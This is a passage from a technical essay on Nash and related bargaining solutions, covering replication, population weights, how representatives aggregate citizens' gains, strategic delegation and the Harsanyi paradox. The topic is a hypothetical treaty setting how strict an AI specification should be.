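The Nash solution gives a party with m copies a weight of m whether payoffs are shared or divided. For shared payoffs, this is the theorem above. For divided payoffs, suppose the gains of A's m copies add up to x and those of B's k copies add up to y. The product of the gains of A's copies is largest when each gets x/m, which makes it x^m / m^m. Similarly, B's copies contribute y^k / k^k. Dividing by the constants m^m and k^k doesn't change which agreement is best, so the solution again maximises x^m × y^k.

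With three copies of A against one B, A's side therefore gets x = 3/4 under both kinds of replication. If each copy receives the full payoff, each gains 3/4, three times B's gain, but if the copies divide it, each gains 1/4, the same as B.

Another axiom leads to the same division. If some bargainers keep their payoffs and the others renegotiate over what remains, the others should reach the same result as before. Suppose two of A's copies leave with 1/4 each. The last copy and B then have 1/2 to divide, and by symmetry each takes 1/4. Treutlein takes this axiom from Lensberg and calls it "very appealing" in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a report on compromises between agents who cannot affect one another.

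Many real agreements would combine shared and divided payoffs. Suppose a treaty sets a strictness level that gives each of a country's m citizens a gain of s, and also pays the country an amount worth D, which the citizens divide equally. Each citizen gains s + D/m, so together they contribute (s + D/m)^m to the product. A representative who used s + D instead would count the money m times. If the payoff were only money, this mistake would not affect the agreement, because it would multiply every possible gain by the same constant. In a mixed package it could change the agreement by making the country look too willing to accept money in place of strictness.

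### Other rules and their response to copies

Unlike other rules, the Nash solution responds to the number of copies of a bargainer in the same way whether payoffs are shared or divided. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each bargainer the same fraction of their best possible gain, the egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain, at the highest level possible, and the utilitarian rule maximises the sum of gains. The last two rules compare gains between people, so they need a common unit of utility and are not scale invariant.

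The problem Vazirani calls the "circle game" is a convenient test. A and B can have any nonnegative gains x and y that satisfy x² + y² ≤ 1. When each party is a single bargainer, all four rules choose x = y = 0.707. The table gives the results when A has three copies and B remains single. Each entry lists x, the payoff that A's copies share or divide, followed by y, B's gain.

| Rule | No replication | Three copies of A share x | Three copies of A divide x |
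|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.866, 0.500 | 0.866, 0.500 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.949, 0.316 |
| Egalitarian | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.949, 0.316 |
| Utilitarian | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.949, 0.316 | 0.707, 0.707 |

The Nash solution maximises x³y, up to a constant. Setting the derivative of log(x³y) to zero along the circle gives 3/x² = 1/y², so x² = 3/4 and y² = 1/4.

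The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every bargainer the same fraction of their best possible gain, which here is 1 for everyone. If the copies share x, this means x = y, however many copies there are. If they divide x, each copy could still gain 1 if the others got nothing. Each copy must then gain as much as B, so with three copies x = 3y and 10y² = 1. The egalitarian rule has the same entries because everyone's best possible gain is the same.

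When each of the three copies gets all of x, the utilitarian sum is 3x + y. On the circle, this sum is largest where x = 3y. When the copies divide x among themselves, their gains add up to x, so the sum is x + y, as it was before replication.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules are unaffected by copies of a bargainer that all receive the same payoff, but are affected by copies that divide one payoff among themselves. The reverse is true of the utilitarian rule. Thomson and Lensberg credit Kalai with observing that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is invariant under his kind of replication, in which all copies receive the same payoff. Thomson showed that it is not invariant when the copies can divide the payoff.

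Theorists disagree about whether a bargaining rule should ignore copies of a player. The review of Thomson's paper lists the Nash solution's response to copies as a drawback, since a party could often get more by posing as two. Treutlein draws the opposite conclusion from an example in which three players allocate a surplus of 1. Two of them have the same utility function, so whatever goes towards their common goal benefits both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that goal half of the surplus. Treutlein thinks this "seems wrong", because three players with separate goals would have received a third each, so the pair should get two thirds, as it does under the Nash solution.

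The example is less decisive than it looks. Both members of the pair benefit fully from whatever goes to their common goal, so all three players gain 1/2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Under the Nash solution, each member of the pair gains 2/3 and the third player gains 1/3. Someone who cares about equal gains per person has a reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky result, while someone who wants resources to benefit more people has a reason to prefer the Nash result. The objection that one player could pose as two is stronger when the organisers cannot check who the copies are, but a census makes it hard for a country to invent citizens.

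When all copies of a bargainer receive the same payoff, the Nash solution lies between the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which ignores the number of copies, and the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's gains. With 1,000 copies of A in the circle game, B would keep 0.707 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but would gain about 0.032 under the Nash solution and 0.001 under the utilitarian rule.

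### Copies and citizens

Replication suggests a possible argument for giving a nation of n people a weight of n. Suppose all 1,805 million people in the four constituencies bargained separately over the strictness level, and everyone wanted what their representative wants. The symmetric Nash solution would be s = 1,460/1,805, or about 0.81. Four representatives with weights proportional to population would choose the same level.

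To derive weights proportional to population from Kalai's theorem, one has to assume that the people in each constituency have identical preferences, that each person has a veto, and that all of them face the same disagreement point.

The assumption of identical preferences allows citizens to have utilities in different units, because the solution is scale invariant, but they must agree on which outcomes are better and on how much risk to take for them. If everyone in P had a gain of √s rather than s, P's 1,400 million citizens would contribute s to the power of 700 million, so they would count for only half their number. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of P's citizens sided with Q. Then 1,040 million people would want more strictness and 765 million would want less. Bargaining among individuals would lead to a level of about 0.58, but a representative who ignored the minority and had a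 weight for all 1,400 million would still push it to 0.81. Few countries are likely to be close to unanimous about how cautious an AI system should be, so the assumption fails in most cases, and what should replace it depends on how a representative deals with internal disagreement.

No country gives each citizen a veto over a treaty. The actual negotiation has four vetoes, one for each representative, and equal weights lead to s = 0.5. Extra vetoes would not obviously make a side stronger. Three identical copies of A would refuse exactly the same offers, so removing two of their vetoes would not change which agreements can pass. The symmetric Nash solution nevertheless gives A's side 3/4 with three copies and 1/2 with one. The vetoes alone do not explain this difference, though three copies might do better in practice if they also got three turns to make offers.

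B's veto, however, is essential. If the four bargainers could decide by majority, A's copies could impose x = 1 and leave B with nothing. Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, analyse a related case in which committee members represent constituencies of different sizes. The members seek a consensus, but any coalition with enough votes under the committee's voting rule can enforce an agreement. They therefore ask which voting rule suits constituencies of unequal size, and use the Nash bargaining solution, as a compromise between equality and efficiency, to reach a recommendation that differs from earlier ones. If an international body could adopt a specification by majority, its designers would also have to consider the voting rule, because counting copies alone would not produce the right outcome.

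An arbitrator could treat the citizens' vetoes as hypothetical and ask what everyone would accept if everyone's consent were necessary. This makes the assumption easier to defend, but the arbitrator then has to argue for it as a moral claim that nobody should have to live under a specification without gaining from it.

Hypothetical vetoes also make it harder to identify the disagreement point. If a government refuses to sign, there may be no shared specification, and analysts can try to estimate what would follow, but a single citizen's refusal has no effect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically, so there are no clear facts about what would happen without an agreement. They consider several possible disagreement points, including the worst available outcome for each theory and a lottery in which each theory dictates the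 choice with a probability equal to its weight. For citizens, the natural disagreement point is a world without a shared specification, but someone has to choose it.

Even then, citizens of one country may not be equally well off without an agreement. Suppose again that A's side has three citizens and B's has one, but one of the three would have a utility of 0.4 if the talks failed, perhaps because a local law already protects them, while the other two would have 0. The product becomes x²(x − 0.4)(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.8 instead of 0.75. Four citizens who would each have 0 without an agreement would also have reached 0.8. The protected citizen therefore counts as two people because they need the agreement less. This may be a fair prediction of how hard they would bargain, but it is a poor reason to give their country more weight.

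### Which copies to count

Even if all of these assumptions held, Kalai's theorem alone would not justify weighting by population. It shows that a description in terms of weights and one in terms of copies lead to the same agreement, for any positive weights. If S, with its 5 million people, had ten times P's weight, one could describe the situation as ten copies of S for each copy of P. The theorem would apply equally well if weights depended on computing power, with one copy for each data centre.

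An argument for population weights therefore needs the further premise that individual people are the bargainers who deserve equal treatment. It also needs to defend using the symmetric Nash solution, which gives a strictness level of 0.81, because other rules treat people equally too. If the 1,805 million people used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, everyone would get the same fraction of a best possible gain of 1, and the level would be 0.5 regardless of population. If they maximised the sum of their gains, with all gains in the same units, the level would be 1.

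Bargaining theory does not settle how quickly weight should rise with numbers either. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, treat groups themselves as the bargainers. They use a consistency axiom and a few invariance and monotonicity conditions to derive a family of solutions in which a group with c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α can be any constant that is zero or positive. Counting citizens as copies corresponds to α = 1 and gives P 280 times the weight of S. With α = 1/2, P would have about 17 times the weight of S, and with α = 0 the two would have equal weights.

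## What a representative maximises on behalf of a population

A weight multiplies the logarithm of a representative's gain. If every citizen has the same gain, the representative can use that figure. If their gains differ, millions of them have to be combined into one number, and the effect of a weight of 1,400 million depends on the method used to combine them.

In the earlier case, 30 per cent of P's citizens side with Q and gain 1 − s, while the rest gain s. Bargaining among all individuals led to a strictness level of 0.58, but a representative who ignored the minority pushed it to 0.81. What would P's representative have to maximise to arrive at 0.58?

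### The condition for matching individuals

Let constituency i have nᵢ members, and write gᵢ₁, gᵢ₂, … for their gains. The symmetric Nash solution among all individuals maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's gains. Constituency i contributes

ln gᵢ₁ + ln gᵢ₂ + … = nᵢ × ln Gᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the geometric mean of its members' gains, the nᵢ-th root of their product. The whole sum is therefore n₁ ln G₁ + n₂ ln G₂ + …, which is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product. Representatives with weights proportional to population reach the same agreement as the individuals would, provided that each representative's gain is the geometric mean of the members' gains.

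The geometric mean is the only way of combining the members' gains that works in every negotiation. Suppose a representative of n people has weight n and combines their gains x into a number F(x), and the only other party is a single person. One draft gives the members gains of x and the other person a gain of y, and a second draft gives them x′ and y′. Bargaining between the individuals selects the first draft if the product of the members' gains, times y, is larger than the same product for the second draft. Bargaining between the representatives selects it if F(x)ⁿ × y is larger than F(x′)ⁿ × y′. Since y and y′ can be any positive numbers, the two comparisons always agree only if F(x)ⁿ is proportional to the product of the members' gains. F must therefore be the geometric mean, apart from a constant factor that scale invariance makes irrelevant.

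For P, the geometric mean is s^0.7 × (1 − s)^0.3. With a weight of 1,400 million, P adds 980 million to the exponent of s and 420 million to the exponent of 1 − s, the same amounts its citizens would have added if they had bargained for themselves.

A representative's weight has to suit the utility function the representative maximises. *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* (2018) treats a family as a single agent, and in one of its models the family settles internal conflicts by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of its members' utilities. A representative who did the same for a country would need a weight of 1, because the product already contains one factor per citizen and a population weight would count the population twice.

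To match the individuals when an agreement is a lottery, the representative must calculate each citizen's expected gain before taking the geometric mean. Suppose a coin toss decides between a draft that gives half the citizens 1 and the rest 0, and a draft that does the reverse. Each draft has a geometric mean of 0, but every citizen's expected gain from the toss is 0.5. Nash's theory still applies, because such a representative values a lottery between two agreements at least as much as the average of their separate values. This keeps the feasible set convex if parties can discard utility.

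The derivation also separates how much each constituency counts from how its members count within it. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) studies a solution in which each person's gain has an exponent of one divided by the size of their group. Every group then has the same total weight, and its representative would again maximise the geometric mean. The solution comes partly from Chae and Heidhues's *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, which interprets a coalition as an institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. One of that paper's axioms allows a single member to bargain for a group whose members are all in the same position, so adding identical members doesn't increase the group's weight. Applied to the four constituencies, this solution gives s =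 0.43.

### Arithmetic means and divided nations

Most people will take the "average gain" that a representative maximises to be the arithmetic mean. We can compare two specifications using a constituency with two equal halves.

| Gains of the two halves | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose one specification gives the two people in a constituency gains of 0.9 and 0.1, and a second gives them 0.5 each. A representative who maximises the arithmetic mean is indifferent between the two, so a mild preference in another constituency can decide the matter. Suppose a neighbouring constituency of one person gains 0.6 from the first specification and 0.4 from the second. If the three people bargained as individuals, they would choose the second, because its Nash product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, while the first's is 0.9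 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054. Two representatives with weights of 2 and 1 who used arithmetic means would choose the first, because its weighted product is 0.5² × 0.6 = 0.15, while the second's is 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.1.

The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when everyone gains the same amount. Models with group weights often assume equal gains within each group. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), for instance, derives its formulas for groups from formulas for individuals by assuming that all members of a group have the same utility. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares the Nash product with the sum of utilities, describes groups of 33 people and proposals that cut the average cost of a medical visit, in one case by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others. An average saving of $51 could mean that everyone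 in the group saves $51, or that 17 people save $99 each and 16 save nothing, in which case the geometric mean is zero.

The table shows the strictness level when P is split 70 to 30 and the other three constituencies remain unanimous. In the last row, P's representative adopts the gain of the median citizen, who belongs to the majority.

| What P's representative maximises | Equal weights | Population weights | P decides alone |
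|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Median citizen's gain | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1 |

P's arithmetic mean is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), or 0.3 + 0.4s, which rises until s = 1. The geometric mean peaks at s = 0.7, because beyond that the minority's percentage losses outweigh the majority's percentage gains when both are weighted by group size. A larger population weight for P therefore moves the agreement toward the majority's favourite if P's representative uses the arithmetic mean, and toward a compromise within P if the representative uses the geometric mean.

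The effect does not appear with equal weights, where the arithmetic mean leads to a slightly lower level than the geometric mean. P's arithmetic mean is already 0.3 at s = 0, so its representative has less to lose from a lenient specification and bargains less hard. The order reverses above s = 0.5, and P's large weight moves the agreement into that range.

Arithmetic means also require a common unit of utility for all citizens. If the minority's gains were multiplied by three, P's mean would become 0.7s + 0.9(1 − s), and its representative would switch to asking for less strictness. The geometric mean would change only by a constant factor.

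The arithmetic mean suits rules that add gains across constituencies instead of multiplying them. A constituency's population times its mean gain is its total gain, so adding the mean gains with population weights gives the sum over all individuals. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) uses that total as the objective when deriving weights for representatives who vote. A body that multiplies gains across nations but adds them within nations follows neither rule consistently.

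That inconsistency may still be worth accepting, because the geometric mean also has a drawback. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that under the Nash product a tiny change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others. If one of ten citizens gains almost nothing from a specification, raising that person's gain from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases the geometric mean even if the gains of the other nine fall from 0.9 to 0.55. Few governments would want their negotiator to make that trade. The objection is weaker if the small number represents something grave, such as bare survival, but then the utilities should reflect this before anyone multiplies them.

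### The median member

A government that has to win elections may care about neither mean. In the simplest model, a democratic representative has the preferences of the median member of the constituency. This requires no utility comparisons between citizens, but the size of the minority doesn't affect the representative's preferences until the minority becomes the majority.

The table gives the agreed level under population weights when P is almost evenly split.

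| What P's representative maximises | 51% of P want more strictness | 49% of P want more strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Median citizen's gain | 0.81 | 0.03 |

With median representation, the specification would go from very strict to very lenient if 28 million people, less than 2 per cent of everyone affected, changed their minds. The arithmetic mean avoids this jump, but strangely, P's huge weight has almost no effect when its population is evenly split. P's representative then gains about 0.5 at every level and hardly cares which one the parties choose, so the level stays close to the 0.15 that Q, R and S would have chosen without P. Under the geometric mean, an evenly split P still pulls the agreement towards the middle, because extreme levels are bad for one half of its population.

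These jumps are largest when citizens fall into two opposed camps. If their favourite levels were spread out evenly, a small change of opinion would move the median only a little. The risk is therefore greatest on issues that divide a country along party lines.

### Vetoes for nations and vetoes for people

Each representative can refuse an agreement that gives the constituency a negative gain. Whether this protects any particular citizen depends on how the representative combines the citizens' gains.

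Suppose an agreement gives 10 per cent of citizens a gain of 1 and the other 90 per cent a loss of 0.1, relative to their disagreement point of having no shared specification. The mean gain is 0.01, so a representative who maximises the arithmetic mean signs, even though most citizens end up worse off. A median representative would refuse this agreement, but might sign one that leaves 49 per cent of citizens far worse off. An agreement is guaranteed to leave nobody below their disagreement point only if each person has a veto.

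The geometric mean does not by itself give each individual a veto, because two losses, −2 and −3, have the same product as gains of 2 and 3. Bergantiños and colleagues therefore restrict their solution to agreements that leave every individual at least as well off as disagreement. In *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents*, the family that bargains internally uses the product only for outcomes that give every member more utility than their outside option, and ranks the rest by a lexicographic rule.

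With a large population, individual vetoes may leave nothing to agree on. Suppose that without an agreement, one citizen of P would have a utility of 0.4 because of a local law, and one citizen of Q would have 0.7. The first would refuse any s below 0.4 and the second any s above 0.3, so two people out of 1,805 million would block every possible level.

Even when acceptable agreements exist, unanimity is harder to reach with more negotiators. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject any offer below a threshold they choose. These declarations bind only with some probability. Under unanimity, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. This is an argument for giving vetoes to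 four representatives rather than to all their citizens.

A delegation could protect minorities without letting a single citizen with no gain block an agreement. It could divide its population into a few large groups, estimate each group's average gain, and maximise the geometric mean of those averages, weighted by group size. A group of 100 million people with no average gain would still block an agreement. The delegation would have to publish its list of groups, though, since it could otherwise hide a minority by merging it with a larger group that benefits.

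### When voters choose a representative unlike themselves

So far the representatives have followed a fixed rule. In practice, voters or governments choose them, and can benefit from choosing someone whose preferences differ from their own.

Suppose the four constituencies are unanimous again and have equal weights. The citizens of P appoint a delegate who is fairly content without a shared specification and would have a utility of 0.2 if the talks failed. The delegate's gain is s − 0.2 instead of s, so the agreement moves from s = 0.5 to about 0.56. The citizens of P are better off because their delegate is harder to please. If the other three constituencies appoint similar delegates, s returns to 0.5 and nobody benefits. If all four choose delegates who would each need a utility above 0.5 to sign, there is no agreement.

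Bargaining theorists since Thomas Schelling in the 1950s have used this logic to predict that voters will choose delegates biased towards the status quo. Other political economists predict that voters will choose delegates who are enthusiastic about change. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) shows that either prediction can be right, depending on the majority needed to pass a decision.

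In Harstad's model, each district appoints a delegate who may value a public project more or less than the district does. A randomly chosen delegate then forms a coalition just large enough to pass a proposal. Its members negotiate over whether to carry out the project and who pays whom, while the districts outside the coalition pay the maximum tax. A district faces two opposing incentives in choosing its delegate.

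1. Inside the coalition, enthusiasm is expensive. For each extra unit by which a delegate values the project, the district pays one unit more, so a reluctant delegate gets a better deal.
2. Enthusiasm helps a delegate get into the coalition, because the member who forms it prefers partners who need little compensation.

When the required majority is small, belonging to the majority coalition is valuable because a few districts share what they take from many. Districts then tend to appoint enthusiastic delegates. As the required majority grows, there are fewer outsiders to tax and more insiders to share with, so districts appoint more reluctant delegates. Under unanimity all districts are in the coalition, so they have only the incentive to appear reluctant.

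If delegates had the same preferences as their districts, unanimity would be the best rule in this model, because a smaller majority would ignore the costs to everyone else. With strategic delegation, however, delegates under unanimity reject some projects that their own voters would want, and a requirement somewhat below unanimity can correct this bias. Harstad finds the prediction arguably consistent with the European Union. The Council usually needs unanimity or a large majority, and it has a reputation for being more attached to the status quo than the Commission and the Parliament, which decide by simple majority.

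A specification that needs every representative's signature is at the unanimity end of this range. The model therefore suggests that the representatives will be less willing to agree than their populations. Two of its features limit how far this applies. First, the delegates can make side payments. Harstad notes that without them, in a simple vote for or against a project, no district would benefit from choosing a delegate unlike itself. But he also suggests that exceptions and changes to a project can serve as payments, and a specification offers plenty of room for exceptions. Second, choosing a delegate strategically can hurt voters if the delegate also has power at home. A minister who is reluctant abroad may also be reluctant about domestic policies that the voters want. As this harm grows, unanimity again becomes the best rule.

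Harstad treats a country and its median voter as the same. Klumpp (2010), in *Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections*, gives a reason to do so when modelling how delegates are chosen. In his model of one-dimensional policy, the candidate whom the median voter likes best can defeat any rival in a pairwise vote, so elections reduce to a game among the median voters. But this candidate need not share the median voter's views. Constituencies elect their median voters if they are similar enough to one another, but elect representatives closer to the status quo than their median voters are if they are sufficiently different.

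Klumpp's explanation is that voters choose a representative closer to the status quo than they are to insure against extreme proposals, rather than to get a better deal. Suppose the status quo is 0 and a voter's ideal policy is 0.5. A representative with the same ideal would accept anything up to 1, which is as far from 0.5 as the status quo is. A representative with an ideal of 0.3 would accept nothing above 0.6, which protects the voter if that representative's vote is decisive and someone extreme makes the proposal. But this representative would propose only 0.3 when it is their turn. Klumpp shows that the resulting policies can be so close to the status quo that a majority in every constituency would prefer a different legislature.

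Anyone who sets bargaining weights by population should expect voters to respond to those weights. Each weight is fixed in advance, but it applies to the utility of a delegate, and voters choose that delegate with the negotiation in mind.

### Bargaining without utility numbers

Every calculation above assumes that someone knows the gains as numbers. A mediator drafting an AI specification might know much less, perhaps only that one government wants a clause stricter and another wants it looser. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, ask what a mediator can do with only this kind of information. They assume that, for any draft, the mediator can learn the direction in which each party would most like to change it, but not how much the party cares.

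No algorithm that learns only which direction each party wants to move from a given point can find the Nash solution in every standard bargaining problem, and the same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose two parties must choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first party's cost is x², the second's is (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they disagree. By symmetry, the Nash solution is x = 0.5. If the first party's cost is x⁴ instead, the Nash solution is about 0.60. But the first party still wants to move towards 0 from everywhere, and the second still wants to move towards 1, so the algorithm receives the same answers as before. A deterministic algorithm must therefore choose the same x in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

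Weights do not help, because the weighted solution also depends on how each party's gain changes as the terms get stricter or looser. In the four-party negotiation, P and R always answer "stricter" and Q and S always answer "looser". These answers fit linear gains, gains of √s, and many others that lead to different agreements.

Gupta and colleagues consider it a weakness that the Nash solution is sensitive to such changes, since a party might exaggerate its utilities or a model might estimate them badly. This is a fair concern about reported numbers. But in Nash's theory, a party with a cost of x⁴ has a different attitude to risk from one with a cost of x², even though both rank outcomes that are certain the same way. If that difference is real, a method that ignores it leaves out something the parties care about.

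An alternative is the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS). The mediator first finds each party's favourite outcome, then moves the current draft in a combination of the parties' preferred directions, weighting each direction by the distance between the draft and that party's favourite. The weights are needed because, if every direction counted equally, two opposed parties would cancel each other out at any draft and the talks would stop wherever they started.

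DiBS treats the parties symmetrically, and its outcome does not change under any order-preserving transformation of a party's utilities. If each party's cost function is smooth and strongly convex, the procedure converges to points that satisfy a standard condition for Pareto optimality. It also satisfies contraction independence when it has only one possible resting point. In one experiment, ten simulated agents arranged themselves on a plane. Squaring half the agents' costs while preserving the signs shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes heavily in favour of those agents, while DiBS still produced a balanced arrangement.

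A mediator can estimate the directions by asking whether a party prefers a new draft to the current one. Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten simulated investors who shared a portfolio of up to 50 stocks. The estimates improved as the number of comparisons per investor at each step rose from 1 to 10,000, and larger portfolios needed more comparisons. Human delegations could not answer thousands of questions per round, but software acting for them might be able to.

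When the parties bargain over a single number, DiBS settles on the arithmetic mean of their favourites, because each party pulls the draft towards its favourite with a force equal to the distance between the two. For the four representatives, this mean is s = 0.5. The published rule has no population weights, but a mediator could multiply each party's pull by its population, which would give s = 0.81 when all four constituencies are unanimous.

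One weakness is that a party can still gain by exaggerating its favourite, though no longer by exaggerating its utilities. If three parties have favourites of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the mean is 0.43, but the third party can raise it to 0.57 by claiming that its favourite is 1. Another weakness is that the result depends on how the drafters measure the clause's strictness. If they used s² instead of s, the midpoint between 0 and 1 would correspond to s = 0.71. DiBS avoids choosing units for utility but needs them for the specification, and a text with many different clauses has no obvious units.

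Asking for directions does not avoid the problem of representing a divided population either. If P is split 70 to 30 and the draft is at s = 0.75, a representative who maximises the geometric mean would ask for less strictness, while one who follows the arithmetic mean or the median citizen would ask for more.

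## Merging and splitting constituencies

So far the list of parties has been fixed, but parties can merge or split. States form blocs, firms create subsidiaries and provinces secede. Such a change can alter the agreement even if the people affected want exactly the same things as before, because the total weight of the new parties may differ from that of the old ones.

### Harsanyi's paradox

Suppose A, B and C divide one unit of money, which they receive only if all three agree. Their utilities are linear, so the symmetric Nash solution gives each of them 1/3. If B and C instead bargain as one party with the same weight as A, and split their share equally, the pair gets 1/2 and each member gets 1/4. B and C each receive a quarter less than they did separately, and A receives the difference.

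John Harsanyi described this effect in a 1977 book, and theorists call it the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. If c out of n people merge into one party and all parties have equal weights, their combined share changes from c/n to 1/(n − c + 1). The share falls whenever 1 < c < n, because c(n − c + 1) − n = (c − 1)(n − c), which is then positive. If 99 out of 100 people merged, their combined share would fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

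Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, trace the paradox to the equal treatment of groups, and call a group's size its natural weight. Giving the pair a weight of 2 and A a weight of 1 is like counting the pair as two bargainers under replication. The agreement then maximises x²(1 − x), where x is the pair's share. This gives x = 2/3, so B and C again get 1/3 each.

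The paradox also appears when the parties share an outcome instead of dividing it. If P and R, who both want a stricter specification, merge into one party with the same weight as each of Q and S, the agreement maximises s(1 − s)², and the strictness level s falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Chae and Heidhues's solution for groups has this paradox because of its axiom that one member can bargain for a group of people in the same position. In the version that Bergantiños and colleagues give, bargaining for the group must not change what that member gets. Suppose B bargains for both B and C. C has to receive as much as B, so the possible payoffs a for A and b for B satisfy a + 2b ≤ 1. The Nash solution to this two-person problem gives A 1/2 and B 1/4. B gets less than A because each unit B gains uses two units of the total, while C's presence gives B no extra weight.

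The paradox matters more when people can leave their group. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, consider it less important where groups are fixed. Their example is countries, seen as coalitions of local governments, negotiating over greenhouse gas emissions. The argument is weaker for a bloc of states or a corporate group, which can break up if that would improve its position.

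### Why a merged party may bargain timidly

A group that divides a payoff among its members may have no utility function of its own. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues compare this to demand theory, where the total demand of many consumers may not correspond to any single utility function. They therefore build a group's preferences from its members' attitudes to risk.

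Suppose a party expects to gain x from an agreement, but there is a small chance that the talks will break down. The party would give up some money to remove that chance. Its marginal risk concession is the amount it would give up per unit of breakdown probability, as that probability approaches zero. If v is the party's utility for money and d is what it has after a breakdown, the marginal risk concession is

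(v(d + x) − v(d)) / v′(d + x).

The Nash solution divides a fixed sum between two parties so that their marginal risk concessions are equal. For a party that receives x and would get nothing without an agreement, this concession is x if its utility is linear and 2x if its utility is the square root of money. When one party of each type divides one unit with the other, the risk-averse party's share x satisfies 2x = 1 − x, so it gets 1/3.

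Chae and Heidhues's solution gives each member of a group of c people an exponent of 1/c. When the parties divide money, the outsider's marginal risk concession must therefore equal the sum of the group members' concessions. For A and the pair of B and C, this means that A's payoff equals B's plus C's, so A gets 1/2. The merged pair would pay as much to avoid a breakdown as B and C would together, so it bargains like one person with a large amount at stake.

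Chae and Heidhues prove that forming a group never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gets anything unless everyone agrees, but that it can benefit them in other situations. In *Buyers' alliances for bargaining power* (2003), they analyse two buyers in separate markets, each negotiating with a different supplier. If the buyers form an alliance, one delegate negotiates both deals and the buyers share the proceeds equally. This can help risk-averse buyers in two ways. A delegate who expects to complete one deal would still have its proceeds if the other failed. The buyers also share the loss from any failure, so each risks half the amount in two negotiations instead of the full amount in one.

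The advantage can be large. Suppose each market has one unit to divide, the suppliers have linear utility and each buyer's utility is the square root of the money received. A buyer who negotiates alone gets 1/3. If the delegate negotiates both deals at the same time and treats each as settled while negotiating the other, the Nash solution gives the alliance about 0.46 in each market, or about 0.46 per buyer. If the buyers also had linear utility, they would get 1/2 either way.

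Chae and Heidhues think this helps to explain why small businesses often buy through cooperatives. The German cooperative Edeka, for example, coordinates supplies for about 5,000 retailers. Governments that negotiated separate contracts with several AI developers might benefit from an alliance for the same reasons. A merger would not bring this advantage if every party had to sign a single specification, because there would be no second deal to fall back on.

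### Turns to speak and rules for ratification

Another explanation of the paradox, suggested by Chae and Heidhues, is that a group which bargains as one party gives up several "rights to talk" (that is, to make proposals) for one, which benefits outsiders. Vidal-Puga (2005) turns this idea into a bargaining game in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*.

1. In each group, a randomly chosen member proposes a division of the payoff, and the other members accept or reject it.
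2. If every group has accepted a proposal from one of its own members, a random draw selects one of these proposals, and the other groups accept or reject it.
3. After a rejection in the second step, the game starts again with probability ρ. Otherwise the group whose proposal failed drops out.

When A bargains with the pair over one unit, the result is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that the draw selects the pair's proposal, and let X be the share the pair expects to get. If the pair proposes, it has to offer A what A would expect after a rejection, which is ρ(1 − X), and can keep the rest. If A proposes, the pair gets ρX. Therefore

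X = q(1 − ρ(1 − X)) + (1 − q)ρX,

which simplifies to X = q. The pair's share equals its chance of making the proposal. In an earlier model of Vidal-Puga's, every group had the same chance, so q was 1/2 and the paradox appeared. If the chance is proportional to group size, q is 2/3 and each person gets 1/3.

Vidal-Puga also applies the model to an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which people can earn something without a general agreement. Players 1 and 2 can each earn 1 alone. Together they can earn 2.5, or only 2 if private information stops them from cooperating fully. The table gives the payoff to each of them. The third column uses the Owen value, a standard solution that treats groups equally.

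| What players 1 and 2 can earn together | Each player's payoff, bargaining separately | Bargaining jointly, groups treated equally | Bargaining jointly, chance to propose proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

Even under equal treatment, joint bargaining benefits the pair if they can earn an extra 0.5 by working together, but not if they can earn nothing extra. With proportional chances to propose, it benefits them in both cases. In the version published in 2012, Vidal-Puga proves that the paradox disappears for all convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it.

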